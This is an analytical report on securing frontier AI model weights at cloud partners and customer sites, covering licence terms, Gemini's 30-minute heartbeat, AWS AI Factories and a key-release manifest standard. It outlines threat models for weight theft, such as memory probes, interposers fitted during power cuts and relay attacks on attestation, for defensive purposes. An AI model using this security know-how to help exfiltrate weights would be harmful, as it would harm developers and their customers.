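These figures do not show what a cloud provider is allowed to do with Claude's weights. Contracts attached to a prospectus may not show it either, because American securities rules let a company black out terms that are immaterial to investors and that it treats as confidential. The existence of the services implies that the providers have the right to host Claude. Anthropic may have granted them no other rights, or it may have granted more to Amazon, which operates Bedrock, than to Microsoft, which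 only hosts Claude.

If a cloud mishandled the weights, Anthropic could withdraw Claude from it but would still owe it payments for the capacity unless the contract excused them. Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. However, a cloud that owns part of Anthropic would itself lose money if the weights leaked.

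### The rights compared

In this table, "unknown" means that the announcements and figures described above don't settle the point.

| Right | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models | Apple, for Gemini-based models | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| To host | Yes, through 2032 | Yes, end date unknown | Yes, end dates unknown |
| To inspect | Probably, since its rights cover weights, architecture and inference code | Unknown | Unknown |
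| To modify or distil | Probably may modify; distillation unknown | Possibly, depending on what "based on" means | Unknown |
| To keep a copy after termination | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| To sublicense | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Is confidential computing pointless against a licensed partner?

If Microsoft has a right to a readable copy of OpenAI's weights, there is little point in hiding the same weights on Azure's servers from Microsoft as a company. OpenAI would break the agreement if it used a key broker to refuse Microsoft something the licence grants.

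But the licence doesn't entitle every Microsoft employee to read the weights. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists about 223,000 full-time employees at the end of June, including 89,000 in operations, a category that includes data centre staff. Hardly any of these employees need to see the weights for their jobs. Decrypting the weights only inside a TEE hides them from an administrator with a grudge and from an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password.

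Subcontractors are another reason to use confidential computing. Microsoft rents many of its data centres, and at the end of June it had signed another $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun. Microsoft's right to read OpenAI's weights does not extend to a landlord's technicians. If the models run in rented buildings, confidential computing gives both companies some protection against the people who maintain the buildings, though those people may have the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

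How much this helps depends on where else Microsoft keeps the weights. If its engineers have a readable copy for fine-tuning, a thief can steal that copy instead of attacking the encrypted servers. Microsoft would need to store it in very few places, limit who could open it, and have the key broker log every key release. The log would also help OpenAI, because an auditor could compare it with what the contract allows.

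A partner with a readable copy can also run the model without the developer's misuse filters. Only the contract can limit what Microsoft does with its copy, and the published terms contain little about such limits beyond the undefined "guardrails" for models built after AGI.

### What a contract offers if the partner breaks it

A developer can ask for an audit clause, which lets it or a firm it appoints examine the partner's records and systems for breaches the developer might otherwise miss. If it discovers a breach, it can sue for damages. It can also ask the court for an injunction, which could require the partner to stop using the weights, delete its copies or withdraw a product built on them. OpenAI and Microsoft haven't announced which of these their contract provides for.

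American trade secret law allows damages and injunctions against thieves as well, but these remedies are much easier to enforce against a listed company. Microsoft's executives can't hide from a court, and the company owns $313.1 billion of property and equipment, sells products that a judge could order off the market, and must tell shareholders about serious legal trouble. A thief may be anonymous, live in a country that ignores American courts, or own nothing that a court could seize.

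Damages alone might not deter a company as large as Microsoft, which made a profit of $133.7 billion in the year to June 2026. At the end of that year it had set aside $553 million for all its legal disputes. The loss from leaked weights would be hard to calculate, too. An injunction against Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would probably deter it more. Its investment in OpenAI may be a better safeguard than either. Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI and recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from it that year, so it would lose heavily if it harmed OpenAI.

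OpenAI could also threaten to end the licence if the contract allows it. Microsoft states in its annual report that its research and product development do not materially depend on any single licence. This is plausible, although companies often include such statements as a matter of form. On the April call, Nadella described Microsoft's own speech and image models and said that Excel users could generate work with Anthropic's Opus and check it with OpenAI's Codex.

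A developer that depends on its host may also be reluctant to sue. According to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*, OpenAI warned investors in early 2026 that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, though OpenAI called this a standard disclosure. Microsoft has also avoided suing. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted at disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon but took no legal action, and that Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement soon afterwards. Renegotiation may be enough to settle a dispute over exclusivity or revenue, but it would not recover a licensed copy of the weights that had reached someone outside both companies.

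## Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google sells Gemini to run on a server in the customer's own building, where anyone with a key to the room can open the case. Microsoft, by contrast, holds OpenAI's weights under a contract between two large companies. Gemini runs on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), a version of Google's cloud for customers' own sites. The connected edition keeps a permanent link to Google, and the air-gapped edition has no outside link. Google has published detailed instructions for the connected edition, so it is the best documented case of a frontier developer's weights on customers' premises.

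### From announcement to product

Google announced on 9 April 2025 that Gemini would come to Google Distributed Cloud (GDC). *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) promised a public preview in the third quarter, on Nvidia Blackwell systems that customers could buy through Google or another supplier. The US government had by then authorised the air-gapped edition of GDC for Secret and Top Secret work. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model that a company could run on its own premises. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their latest models that way at the time.

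Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped edition of Google Distributed Cloud on 27 August 2025 and put the connected edition into preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). It is a little surprising that the air-gapped edition came first, since a developer has less control over a machine it can't contact. The public preview of the connected software followed on 3 September, with known faults that included occasional failures to deploy the model (Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025)).

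In April 2026, Google offered connected customers a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models on two newer generations of servers, which use Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). Cirrascale, a small cloud company in San Diego, announced its own Gemini appliance at the same time. By the end of October, Gemini 3.5 Flash and B300 servers were generally available on the air-gapped edition, according to *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026).

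The connected edition seems to have moved more slowly. In June 2026, Google's technical documentation still listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older H200 server. In September, Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* still described a public preview limited to one cloud region. Some preview customers probably have newer machines than the documentation lists.

Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models. The August 2025 release also included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the 2026 announcements concern Flash. A thief who broke into one of the newer servers therefore might not get Google's most capable model. Google hasn't given security as a reason for choosing Flash, and smaller models are also easier to fit on one server.

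### One server in the customer's building

Each deployment of the connected edition runs on a single server. Google Cloud supports only a Dell XE9680 with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, two fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and 2 TB of ordinary memory. The customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The customer is therefore both host and user, and Google is both developer and operator.

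Before the model arrives, according to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the customer sends Google the server's service tag and the security codes of its data drives. The customer then starts the server under Ubuntu, an ordinary Linux system, runs a Google validation program with full administrator rights, and sends Google the results. A Google technician visits and replaces Ubuntu with Google's software.

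During the visit, Google can check that the right machine is in the right room, but its instructions don't provide for later inspections. The customer connects the server's management controller to its own network and has the controller's password during set-up. The controller is a small separate computer that can restart the server and update its firmware. The parts list includes Dell's "Keep Your Hard Drive" service, which lets a customer keep a failed drive instead of returning it. Such a drive might contain an encrypted copy of the weights.

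Google therefore has to check the machine remotely. Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines (CVMs), and the Xeon processor signs a report of what they have loaded. Google refers to this by two Intel names, SGX and TDX. TDX relies on SGX, Intel's older TEE, to sign its reports. The customer must open an account with Intel's certificate service and give Google the access key. The key lets Google fetch certificates for the customer's processors, but it can't be used to forge a report.

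This arrangement is better for the developer than Amazon Bedrock's because the signature comes from Intel's hardware rather than the host's own. Google says the design protects both model weights and prompts while they are in use (Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*). Its public instructions don't describe key release, though the server does contact Google for attestation and model downloads.

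Withholding a key can't stop a machine that is already running, so Google adds a heartbeat, a repeated exchange between the server and Google's attestation service. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the CVMs shut down and stay down until it resumes. Someone who steals the server can't run the model elsewhere, because the machine would have to pass Google's checks again first. Google could also cut off a customer by refusing to answer the heartbeat, though it doesn't describe doing so.

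This makes the service less reliable for the customer. Many organisations buy local servers to avoid depending on an outside connection, but here the model stops half an hour after a cable is cut.

The timer also has to be protected from tampering by the customer. The server sets its clock from Google's time servers over the customer's network, and a customer might delay or forge the time messages. A careful design would measure the 30 minutes with the processor's own counter, using software that the attestation covers. Google hasn't published whether it does this.

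### What the GPUs protect

Intel's report covers the CPU and the CVM, but most of the running model is in the GPUs. SiliconANGLE reports that GDC supports confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs, and Dell claims that models and data stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". Google's installation instructions describe no attestation of the GPUs. The firewall rules let the server reach Google's addresses and one Intel address but no Nvidia address, although a full check of an Nvidia GPU includes querying an Nvidia online service for revoked certificates. Google may relay that query through its own servers, which would be simple to arrange, or it may rely on stored responses or skip the query.

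The protection the GPUs provide depends on their generation. The H200, like the H100, is a Hopper GPU, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs.

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both encrypt the link to the CPU. On the H100, the CVM and the GPU can also detect whether the traffic has been altered, as Ubuntu describes for Google's public cloud. Hopper encrypts in software, while Blackwell can encrypt in hardware if the CPU supports it, which mainly makes encryption faster.

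Hopper and Blackwell differ more in how they protect the links between GPUs. When a large model is spread over eight GPUs, they have to exchange data for every token, over fast connections that Nvidia calls NVLink. This data is mostly intermediate results, though software can also copy weights from one GPU to another. Hopper sends it unencrypted. To protect it on an eight-GPU Hopper server, Nvidia's design assigns all the GPUs, and the switches between them, to a single CVM, so that no other tenant shares the links. This protects against software attacks but not against a probe on the circuit board, although signals this fast are very hard to tap. Blackwell adds encryption to NVLink.

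On the server that Google documents, the weights spend nearly all their time in the GPU's own memory, which Hopper, unlike Blackwell, leaves unencrypted. There they are protected only by the chip's firewall and the difficulty of getting a probe into a sealed package without destroying it. A thief would need a specialist laboratory and might ruin several expensive GPUs before succeeding.

The server's 2 TB of ordinary memory is easier to reach, because it sits in sixteen slotted modules that anyone with a screwdriver can remove. If the weights pass through the CVM's memory on their way to the GPUs, the Xeon encrypts them there, but TEE.fail defeated that kind of encryption. Newer GPUs wouldn't fix this, because the weakness is in the CPU's memory encryption.

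Nvidia and its partners describe the protection more broadly. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that confidential computing would secure sensitive code in the Gemini models against unauthorised access and leaks. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* says the protection on Blackwell covers both the user's prompts and fine-tuning data and the model itself. These descriptions fit an attack by a dishonest administrator better than physical tampering by the hardware's owner.

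### What a 30-minute heartbeat can stop

If the isolation failed and someone at the customer's site could read the GPUs' memory, they would have access to at most 1,128 GB of data, because each of the eight H200s has 141 GB. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the copy on this server must fit within that limit if it runs entirely from GPU memory. It is probably much smaller, since the GPUs also need room for users' conversations.

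The server has four network ports of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each. Together they can carry 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB a second, so transferring 1,128 GB would take about 23 seconds. Google's instructions call for a cable in only one port, or two with the second as a spare, which leaves 100 Gb/s in normal use, though the customer could plug in more cables. An outside intruder would have to use the internet connection, for which Google asks for an upload speed of at least 100 megabits per second.

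| Route out of the server | Speed | Time to copy 1,128 GB | Full copies in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four ports | 400 Gb/s | 23 seconds | about 80 |
| One port, as Google's instructions have it | 100 Gb/s | 90 seconds | about 20 |
| Internet upload at Google's minimum | 0.1 Gb/s | 25 hours | about one-fiftieth |

These are the limits of the network, and a real attack might read the memory much more slowly. A slow attack could still steal the weights, because copying doesn't interrupt the heartbeat. The server would keep exchanging messages with Google whether the copy took 23 seconds or a month. A heartbeat every minute, or even every second, would have the same weakness. It would catch a server that lost its connection or loaded the wrong software, but a thief who only reads memory needn't cause either.

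The slow upload in the last row helps against a remote intruder, who would have to send data for a whole day unnoticed. It doesn't help against the customer, who can copy the data to a disk in the same room. A thief who extracted the decryption key would hardly need the network, because a typical key is 32 bytes long and the encrypted weights may already be on the server's drives.

The heartbeat is more useful against unauthorised use. If Google stops answering heartbeats from a customer that has broken its terms, and the isolation holds, that customer can use the model for another 30 minutes at most. None of the cloud arrangements described earlier has a published limit of this kind.

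### What Google can see of the use

The connection could also carry reports on how the customer uses Gemini, though Google seems to collect little. It tells customers that all their data stays on their premises, and the release notes mention only technical metrics that go to Google's monitoring service. One possible exception is a "recitation check service" at Google, listed in the firewall rules, which presumably checks whether an answer repeats existing text at length. Google doesn't explain what the server sends for this check. To be consistent with Google's promise about data, the server could send a fingerprint of the text but not the text itself.

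The customer decides who may use the model. It issues its own access keys, which are valid for up to 366 days and can be used to send requests from outside the local network. Sambi describes a gateway for GDC that logs every request, but presents it as an aid to the customer's own audits. SiliconANGLE likewise mentions built-in tools that enterprises can use to detect harmful content.

Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertised one flat licence per server, "without limits, tracking or surprise costs", so Google doesn't even need to count tokens for billing. Google could cut off a customer that broke its usage policy, but it would probably have to learn of the breach from someone else.

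### The air-gapped edition

The air-gapped edition omits the heartbeat and everything else that needs a connection. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation* describes it as a platform for organizations that need complete physical and logical isolation. According to Sambi, it runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies. Google therefore controls what it ships, but not what happens to the machine afterwards.

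Sachin Gupta, a Google Cloud vice-president, told Fierce Network (*Air-gapped clouds fill a weird niche. Here's what you need to know*) that customers can fetch new versions from a secure repository and install them without connecting the appliance to the internet. Attestation is still possible at an air-gapped site, but a verifier inside the perimeter would have to do it, using reference values and lists of revoked certificates that someone had carried in. If Google learned that a processor was unsafe, it could not force the site to respond.

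The move to B300 servers improves the protection somewhat, since Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs. This protection matters more here than on the connected edition, because an air-gapped machine isn't expected to call Google, so a customer could work on it for months without causing a missed call. However, most buyers are defence and intelligence agencies or operators of critical infrastructure, and many have their own guards and locked rooms. These protect the weights from outsiders but not from the buyer.

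Customers of the air-gapped edition accept some loss of capability in return for isolation. In mid-2026, Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* listed a context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) of up to 32,000 tokens for that edition. The connected edition's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a window of 128,000 tokens, and Shirodkar's 2025 announcement mentioned a million.

### Cirrascale's appliance

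Cirrascale's product doesn't clearly match either edition. Cirrascale sells it connected or fully air-gapped, in its own data centres or on the customer's site. Network World (2026) describes a Dell machine with Intel and Nvidia chips, which resembles the server for the connected edition. But the connected edition can't run for more than half an hour without Google, and Sambi wrote that the air-gapped edition runs on hardware from Google. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, told VentureBeat (*Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the machine and that it is "completely outside of Google". Google may approve the hardware without owning it, or this may be a third variant that Google hasn't documented.

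Driggers also gave a more dramatic account of the security than Google has published. These claims come from him, and he is a reseller with a product to sell:

- The model exists only in volatile memory, the kind that loses its contents without power, so it disappears when the machine goes off.
- If anyone violates the confidential computing protections, the machine shuts down and records a marker of the violation.
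- A machine with that marker has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.
- To get a new version of Gemini, the customer connects the machine to Google briefly over a private line. For a customer that can never connect, Cirrascale takes the server away, purges it and brings another with the new model.

At least one of Driggers's other statements looks too strong. He called the product "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing, and Cirrascale promises "no capability compromise" on its product page. Both claims are hard to reconcile with Google's figure of 32,000 tokens for the air-gapped edition, unless Cirrascale has a separate arrangement.

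The tamper marker is plausible, because servers can detect an opened case and attestation can detect altered firmware. But a device that reads memory traffic without changing it may go undetected, and an attacker may have copied the weights before the machine shuts down. The marker also relies on the customer to send the machine back. A bank that triggered it by accident would do so, but a customer trying to steal the model would have little reason to, particularly if it owned the hardware. Cirrascale would then have only its contract to rely on.

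### After a power cut

If switching off the machine erases the model from volatile memory, as claimed, the model must be reloaded when the power returns. Each possible source for that reload weakens the claim or makes the product harder to use.

A connected machine could download the model again. Google asks for a download speed of at least 1 Gb/s, and at 1 Gb/s a model that filled all eight GPUs would take two and a half hours to download. It would be quicker to keep an encrypted copy on the server's own drives and request only the key from Google. Google probably does this, because the connected server has six drives, totaling 92 TB, for storing data for the CVMs that serve the model. In that case, the readable weights are lost when the power goes off, as Driggers said, but the encrypted file stays on the drives.

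An air-gapped server can't download a new copy of the model or a new key from Google. After every power failure, Cirrascale could send someone with either one, or replace the whole server. Few banks would accept losing their model for a day or more because of a blown fuse. Backup power would make these outages rarer, but servers also need restarts for repairs and updates.

The remaining option is to store both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them on site. The server could keep the key in a security chip that releases it only when the right software has started. The machine could then recover from a power cut by itself, but the model would not be "gone" when the server was unplugged. The customer would still have the encrypted file, the chip with the key and as much time as it wanted to attack them. A key lease, which expires unless the developer renews it, would limit that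 time if the machine enforced it reliably. Driggers didn't explain which method the appliance uses. Until Cirrascale or Google does, the safest interpretation of his claim is that the unencrypted weights disappear when the power goes off.

Google would face the same problem on a larger scale if it carries out its plan, announced in November 2026, to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners operate in Europe and other regions. According to a Taiwanese press report, *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), the partner can keep the system running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block Google's updates in extreme cases. Customers or partners can also hold the root encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure, but those keys control access to customers' data and don't protect Gemini's weights from the partner.

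Google hasn't given a launch date. A 30-minute heartbeat would defeat the purpose of a cloud that is supposed to run for a year while disconnected. For Gemini to keep running there that long, even after a restart, Google will have to leave the partner with everything needed to start it.

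## Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

Google plans to let partners run Gemini for up to a year without a connection. Amazon, by contrast, will put Claude and OpenAI's models in a customer's building but have its own staff run the machines.

In December 2025, AWS launched AI Factories, which are private sections of Amazon's cloud inside customers' data centres. It added Claude a year later at its re:Invent conference, and said Claude had never before run inside customers' own data centres (Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026)). AWS now lists OpenAI's models on the same terms. Before April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have made this difficult.

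The customer supplies the space and power, AWS installs and runs the machines, and Anthropic or OpenAI supplies the weights. The customer is therefore the host and AWS is the operator. According to its FAQ, AWS allows customers to put a factory in rented space, which brings in a landlord, or to share it with a "trusted community" such as several government agencies. AWS also tells customers that they needn't negotiate separately with each model's developer. Anthropic may therefore have no negotiated contract with the customer, and would depend on AWS to set the customer's obligations.

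### Models, customers and gaps

Customers can choose from Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable available in a limited number of regions, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026). So in some places Anthropic will allow a Fable model to run in a customer's building, although it doesn't yet offer one on Microsoft's Azure servers. AWS doesn't name the OpenAI models on its product page. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the choice of models from both developers will vary by geography.

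Amazon names three organisations that are "looking to" bring Claude on-premises: the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company. Wheatley writes that Akbank is already using it. Amazon's wording is safer to rely on. AWS needs about three to six months to install a factory after the customer hands over a prepared site, so Akbank could be running Claude on-premises now only if it already had a factory.

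Amazon hasn't announced a price or a list of countries. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* points out that Amazon also hasn't said whether the offer is generally available or still in preview, or what happens to the hardware when a customer leaves.

### What zero operator access covers

AWS promises "zero operator access", meaning that its own staff have no way into the machines, and it extends this promise to AI Factories in the FAQ. For AI work, the promise also has to cover the accelerators (the AI chips), because an engineer with an accelerator diagnostic tool could otherwise bypass all the protections on the main processor. Amazon says that Nitro v7, the newest generation of its security and networking hardware, provides zero operator access for both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

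It is unclear what v7 adds, because AWS already made this claim for Trainium and GPUs in 2024, as AWSInsider reported. When AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced v7, he talked mostly about speed. The new card carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as v6 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). At that rate, copying the full memory of the GPUs in Google's server would take under six seconds. Garman's remarks on security were general and didn't describe a mechanism.

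Yet Amazon calls v7 one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to on-premises deployment, according to *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026). If so, v7 presumably adds something that v6 lacked, perhaps protection against physical tampering, but Amazon hasn't explained what. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to agree. Сизов notes that companies increasingly choose open models because they can run them on their own hardware, and AI Factories get Claude into data centres that would otherwise be closed to it.

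The "operator" in the phrase is AWS, so the narrow version of the claim doesn't cover the customer's guards and electricians. AWS goes further on its product page and promises that "no one, including AWS," can access a customer's sensitive AI workloads. But that promise is made to the customer and covers only the customer's own work. Anthropic also has to protect its weights from the customer, and vendors don't advertise that kind of protection to the people they're selling to.

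### An Amazon signature on an Amazon chip

Unlike Intel, AMD or Nvidia attestation reports, Nitro reports are signed by the company that runs the server, which makes them weak evidence in AWS's own regions. AWS engineers also write the Nitro cards' firmware and can replace part of it while the machine is running, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs the cards, also designs Trainium, so on a Trainium server Amazon designs both the accelerator and the security hardware, writes the firmware, signs the measurements and operates the server.

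In an AI Factory, however, the customer hosts the hardware, and a report signed by AWS hardware is as independent of the customer as Intel's report on a Google server is of Google. A developer that worries mainly about the customer therefore loses little by relying on Nitro, though Nitro gives it no added protection against AWS.

Nitro may have an advantage against a dishonest customer. Anyone can buy a server with an Intel processor and practise attacks on it, and a careless key broker would accept that server because its chip is genuine. AWS doesn't sell Nitro hardware, and it knows which machines it installed and where, so it could refuse keys to all others. But fewer outsiders have had the chance to attack Nitro, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of security than it is for a chip that researchers can buy.

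On Nvidia hardware, Anthropic could check the system's protection using evidence from Nvidia as well as AWS. The Nvidia GPUs listed in AWS's FAQ are all from the Blackwell generation and can sign reports with Nvidia's keys. However, AWS credits Nitro with the protection, and neither the FAQ nor the product page mentions Nvidia's confidential mode, though AWS may still use it. Trainium customers have no such option, because the chip's evidence would also come from AWS.

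### Promises about prompts, and one about weights

Amazon's promises mostly concern the customer's data. Prompts and answers stay in the customer's data centre while the model processes them. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have access to them, and neither the developers nor AWS will use them for training. Customers can encrypt stored data with keys that AWS staff can't use, and can keep those keys outside AWS. KBY Technologies advises customers to get such promises written into a contract rather than rely on an announcement. Some may already be binding, since Wilson states that AWS's Service Terms include its restrictions on operator access.

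AWS says much less about the weights. Wilson says inference must happen "without exposing inputs or model weights to operators", but he was describing Nitro in general, some months before v7 launched, and he too was concerned with operators. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no statement that a customer owns the weights or may take them along, and no independent audit of zero operator access in the factories. The NCC Group review of Nitro came out more than two years before the first AI Factory.

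Amazon's main assurance about the security of the weights is that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". Amazon doesn't say what the requirements are, who checked that AWS meets them, or whether they apply to the customer's building as well as to AWS's equipment. Neither Anthropic's ASL-3 standard nor its 2025 paper with Pattern Labs is a list of conditions for AI Factories, and Amazon doesn't describe how key release works in them.

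Amazon's statement is still a reason to believe the requirements exist. Anthropic announced the service jointly with AWS and would lose more than anyone if the claim were false, so it is probably satisfied with the arrangement. But outsiders can't tell from the statement how demanding the requirements are. AWS doesn't make a similar statement about OpenAI on the product page or in the FAQ.

### The customer's guards and the customer's power

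AWS decides who enters its own data centres, what the cameras record and what people can take out. In an AI Factory, the customer or its landlord controls at least the outer doors. Amazon says it manages the factories to the same security and operational standards as its own regions, and it assesses each site beforehand. AWS can apply those standards fully to the software, but less easily to a building where another company controls entry.

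The FAQ doesn't cover who may enter the room, whether the racks detect tampering, or how AWS disposes of failed parts. AWS may well settle these points privately with each customer, and its Service Terms may cover some of them. KBY Technologies suggests that customers ask which AWS staff can enter their building. Anthropic would want to know which of the customer's staff can enter the room with the racks, and whether they can go in alone.

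AWS also offers to enforce customers' nationality or security clearance requirements for local AWS personnel. This protects a government's data from foreign spies, but it weakens the protection of the weights if that government wants them. Its own agencies would vet the technicians who handle the servers, and most of those technicians would live under its laws.

Some of the people on site may not be AWS employees. The consultant Larry Carvalho told TechTarget that AWS needs "boots on the ground" to install and maintain the hardware, and that Amazon has partners who can install Outposts, its older product for customers' premises (*AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*). AWS reserves the operation of AI Factories for its own personnel, but it is less clear whether "operate" includes installing racks or replacing fans.

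The customer also controls the power, which gives it another way to tamper with the servers. A power cut clears the weights from the accelerators' memory, but it also lets someone open a server and fit an interposer while the machine can't report anything. AWS would notice the outage and could inspect every affected server before releasing keys again. But inspections would delay restoring service after an ordinary blackout, when the customer would want it back quickly and AWS has service agreements to meet.

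A failed accelerator or drive would reveal little to a thief, provided that AWS encrypts everything it stores. The accelerator has lost the contents of its memory, and the drive should hold only ciphertext. A failed security card could be more useful, because a thief could study it for months to learn how to attack a working one. Someone could also tamper with replacement parts, which may pass through the customer's loading bay before AWS installs them. Attestation should detect altered firmware but could miss an added probe.

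### Compared with one sealed server

Google's connected edition of Gemini is the closest alternative with published details.

| | Gemini on one connected server | AWS AI Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Eight GPUs | Up to thousands of accelerators |
| Source of the hardware | The customer buys it from Dell | AWS delivers it |
| Operator | Google, remotely after one visit | AWS, with local staff |
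| Signer of the main attestation | Intel | Probably AWS |
| If the connection fails | The model stops after 30 minutes | The FAQ doesn't say |

AWS has a better supply chain than Google. Google's customer has full control of the server before Google takes over, but AWS brings in the same equipment it uses in its own regions and manages it from delivery, so its customer has no comparable period of control over a working machine.

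The weights are harder to guard in a larger factory. If a copy of a model needs eight accelerators, a site with 1,000 of them can hold 125 copies, and a thief needs to steal only one. A larger site also needs more repairs. If one accelerator in a hundred fails each year, a single server with eight accelerators would need a replacement about once every twelve years, while the site with 1,000 would need ten a year. Each replacement involves a visit, a new part and an old part to account for. Some sites may be far larger. Humain, a Saudi AI company, describes its AI Factory as the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey", although AWS doesn't link that site to Claude.

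Permanent on-site staff can notice things that a remote operator would miss, such as an open cabinet or a technician nobody recognises, but a thief could also bribe them. Whether they improve security overall depends mostly on the rules for the room that holds the hardware, which AWS hasn't published in the FAQ.

Withdrawing a model from a factory should be easier than withdrawing it from a machine the customer runs, because AWS could delete Claude at Anthropic's request without the customer's help. Cornelißen describes the customer as having brought the cage into its own house while AWS and Anthropic keep the key. But Anthropic would need a reason to withdraw the model, and since it can't see the prompts, it would probably depend on AWS or the customer to report misuse.

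AWS's control also depends on the factory's connection to its parent AWS region, through which customers and AWS manage it. Cornelißen found no description from AWS or Anthropic of a factory running entirely offline, but AWS doesn't say in the FAQ whether Claude would stop if the link failed. A customer that wanted to keep the model could disconnect the factory and lock AWS's staff out of the building. The customer would then have a running copy of Claude unless the software shut itself down.

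## The Weight Custody Manifest and key release at disconnected sites

Whether a disconnected machine stops by itself depends on the software that received the key to the weights and the conditions attached to that key. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open specification for such conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, as saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer," and reports that the specification comes with a Python software kit and a public test suite. WCM is still a draft, but it is a useful guide to what key release involves because Google and AWS have published little about how they do it.

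### What the manifest contains

The manifest is a signed file that accompanies the encrypted weights. According to Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation), it identifies the weights and sets the policy for unlocking them. The policy lists the measurements of the serving programs the developer has approved and the kinds of hardware evidence a machine must supply. The manifest can also link to a signature made with OpenSSF Model Signing, a separate scheme for showing who published a model.

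Two parties sign the manifest: the developer, which WCM calls the builder, and a custodian, which runs the key broker. This means neither can loosen the policy alone. But if the custodian won't sign a replacement manifest, the developer may also be unable to tighten the policy, for example by removing a serving program with a newly discovered bug. A developer that acts as its own custodian avoids this problem, but at a disconnected site the custodian may have to be the customer or one of its contractors.

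Valid signatures don't make a manifest trustworthy, because anyone can generate two keys and sign a lax policy with them. The broker therefore has to be configured in advance with the manifest it will accept. It will then reject any other manifest a thief presents, even one with valid signatures.

### From challenge to sealed key

The exchange takes place when a protected machine starts and needs the weights.

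1. The CVM generates a new pair of transport keys. It will send out the public half and keep the private half in its protected memory.
2. It asks the key broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once. A report recorded last month can't contain today's number, so the host can't replay an old one.
3. The CPU signs a report that contains the CVM's measurement and a fingerprint of the challenge and the public transport key. (Intel's and AMD's reports both have a 64-byte field for data of this kind.) If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU signs a report tied to the same challenge.
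4. The broker traces the certificates up to the chip makers' roots, checks the signatures and looks for revoked certificates. It also checks that the challenge is the one it issued and that the measurements appear in the manifest.
5. If any check fails, the broker sends no key. Otherwise it seals the weight key, which means that it encrypts the key with the public transport key.
6. The CVM opens the sealed key with its private transport key, decrypts the weights and starts serving the model.

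The transport key prevents relay attacks. Suppose a customer runs two CVMs, one with the approved program and one with a program that writes the weights to disk. The second CVM requests a challenge, passes it to the approved CVM, and forwards the approved CVM's report to the broker. The report is genuine and fresh, but the key the broker returns can be decrypted only with the private transport key inside the approved CVM, so the second CVM cannot use it.

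The GPU must be tied to the CPU in a similar way. If the CPU and GPU reports contain the same challenge, both are new, but the GPU that signed might be in another server. Intel explains that trust in a GPU relies on the CPU's TEE, which manages the secure channel between the two. The program inside the CVM therefore has to confirm that the GPU receiving the weights is the one that signed the report.

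Because attestation can't show that the approved program is safe, somebody has to review it for every path by which the weights or the key could leave. Nvidia's design for running proprietary models on customers' sites closes some of these paths by allowing no remote login, no root shell and no commands from outside the container. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also lists tests in which the system must refuse a modified system image, a GPU with confidential mode switched off, out-of-date verification data, the wrong runtime setting and an administrator's command. This is a good list for any developer to copy, whether or not it uses WCM.

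### How permission ends

Under WCM, a machine must renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, the program must stop serving the model and wipe the key. The developer can therefore withdraw the model by declining the renewal, without sending an order that the host could block. Google's 30-minute heartbeat works on the same principle.

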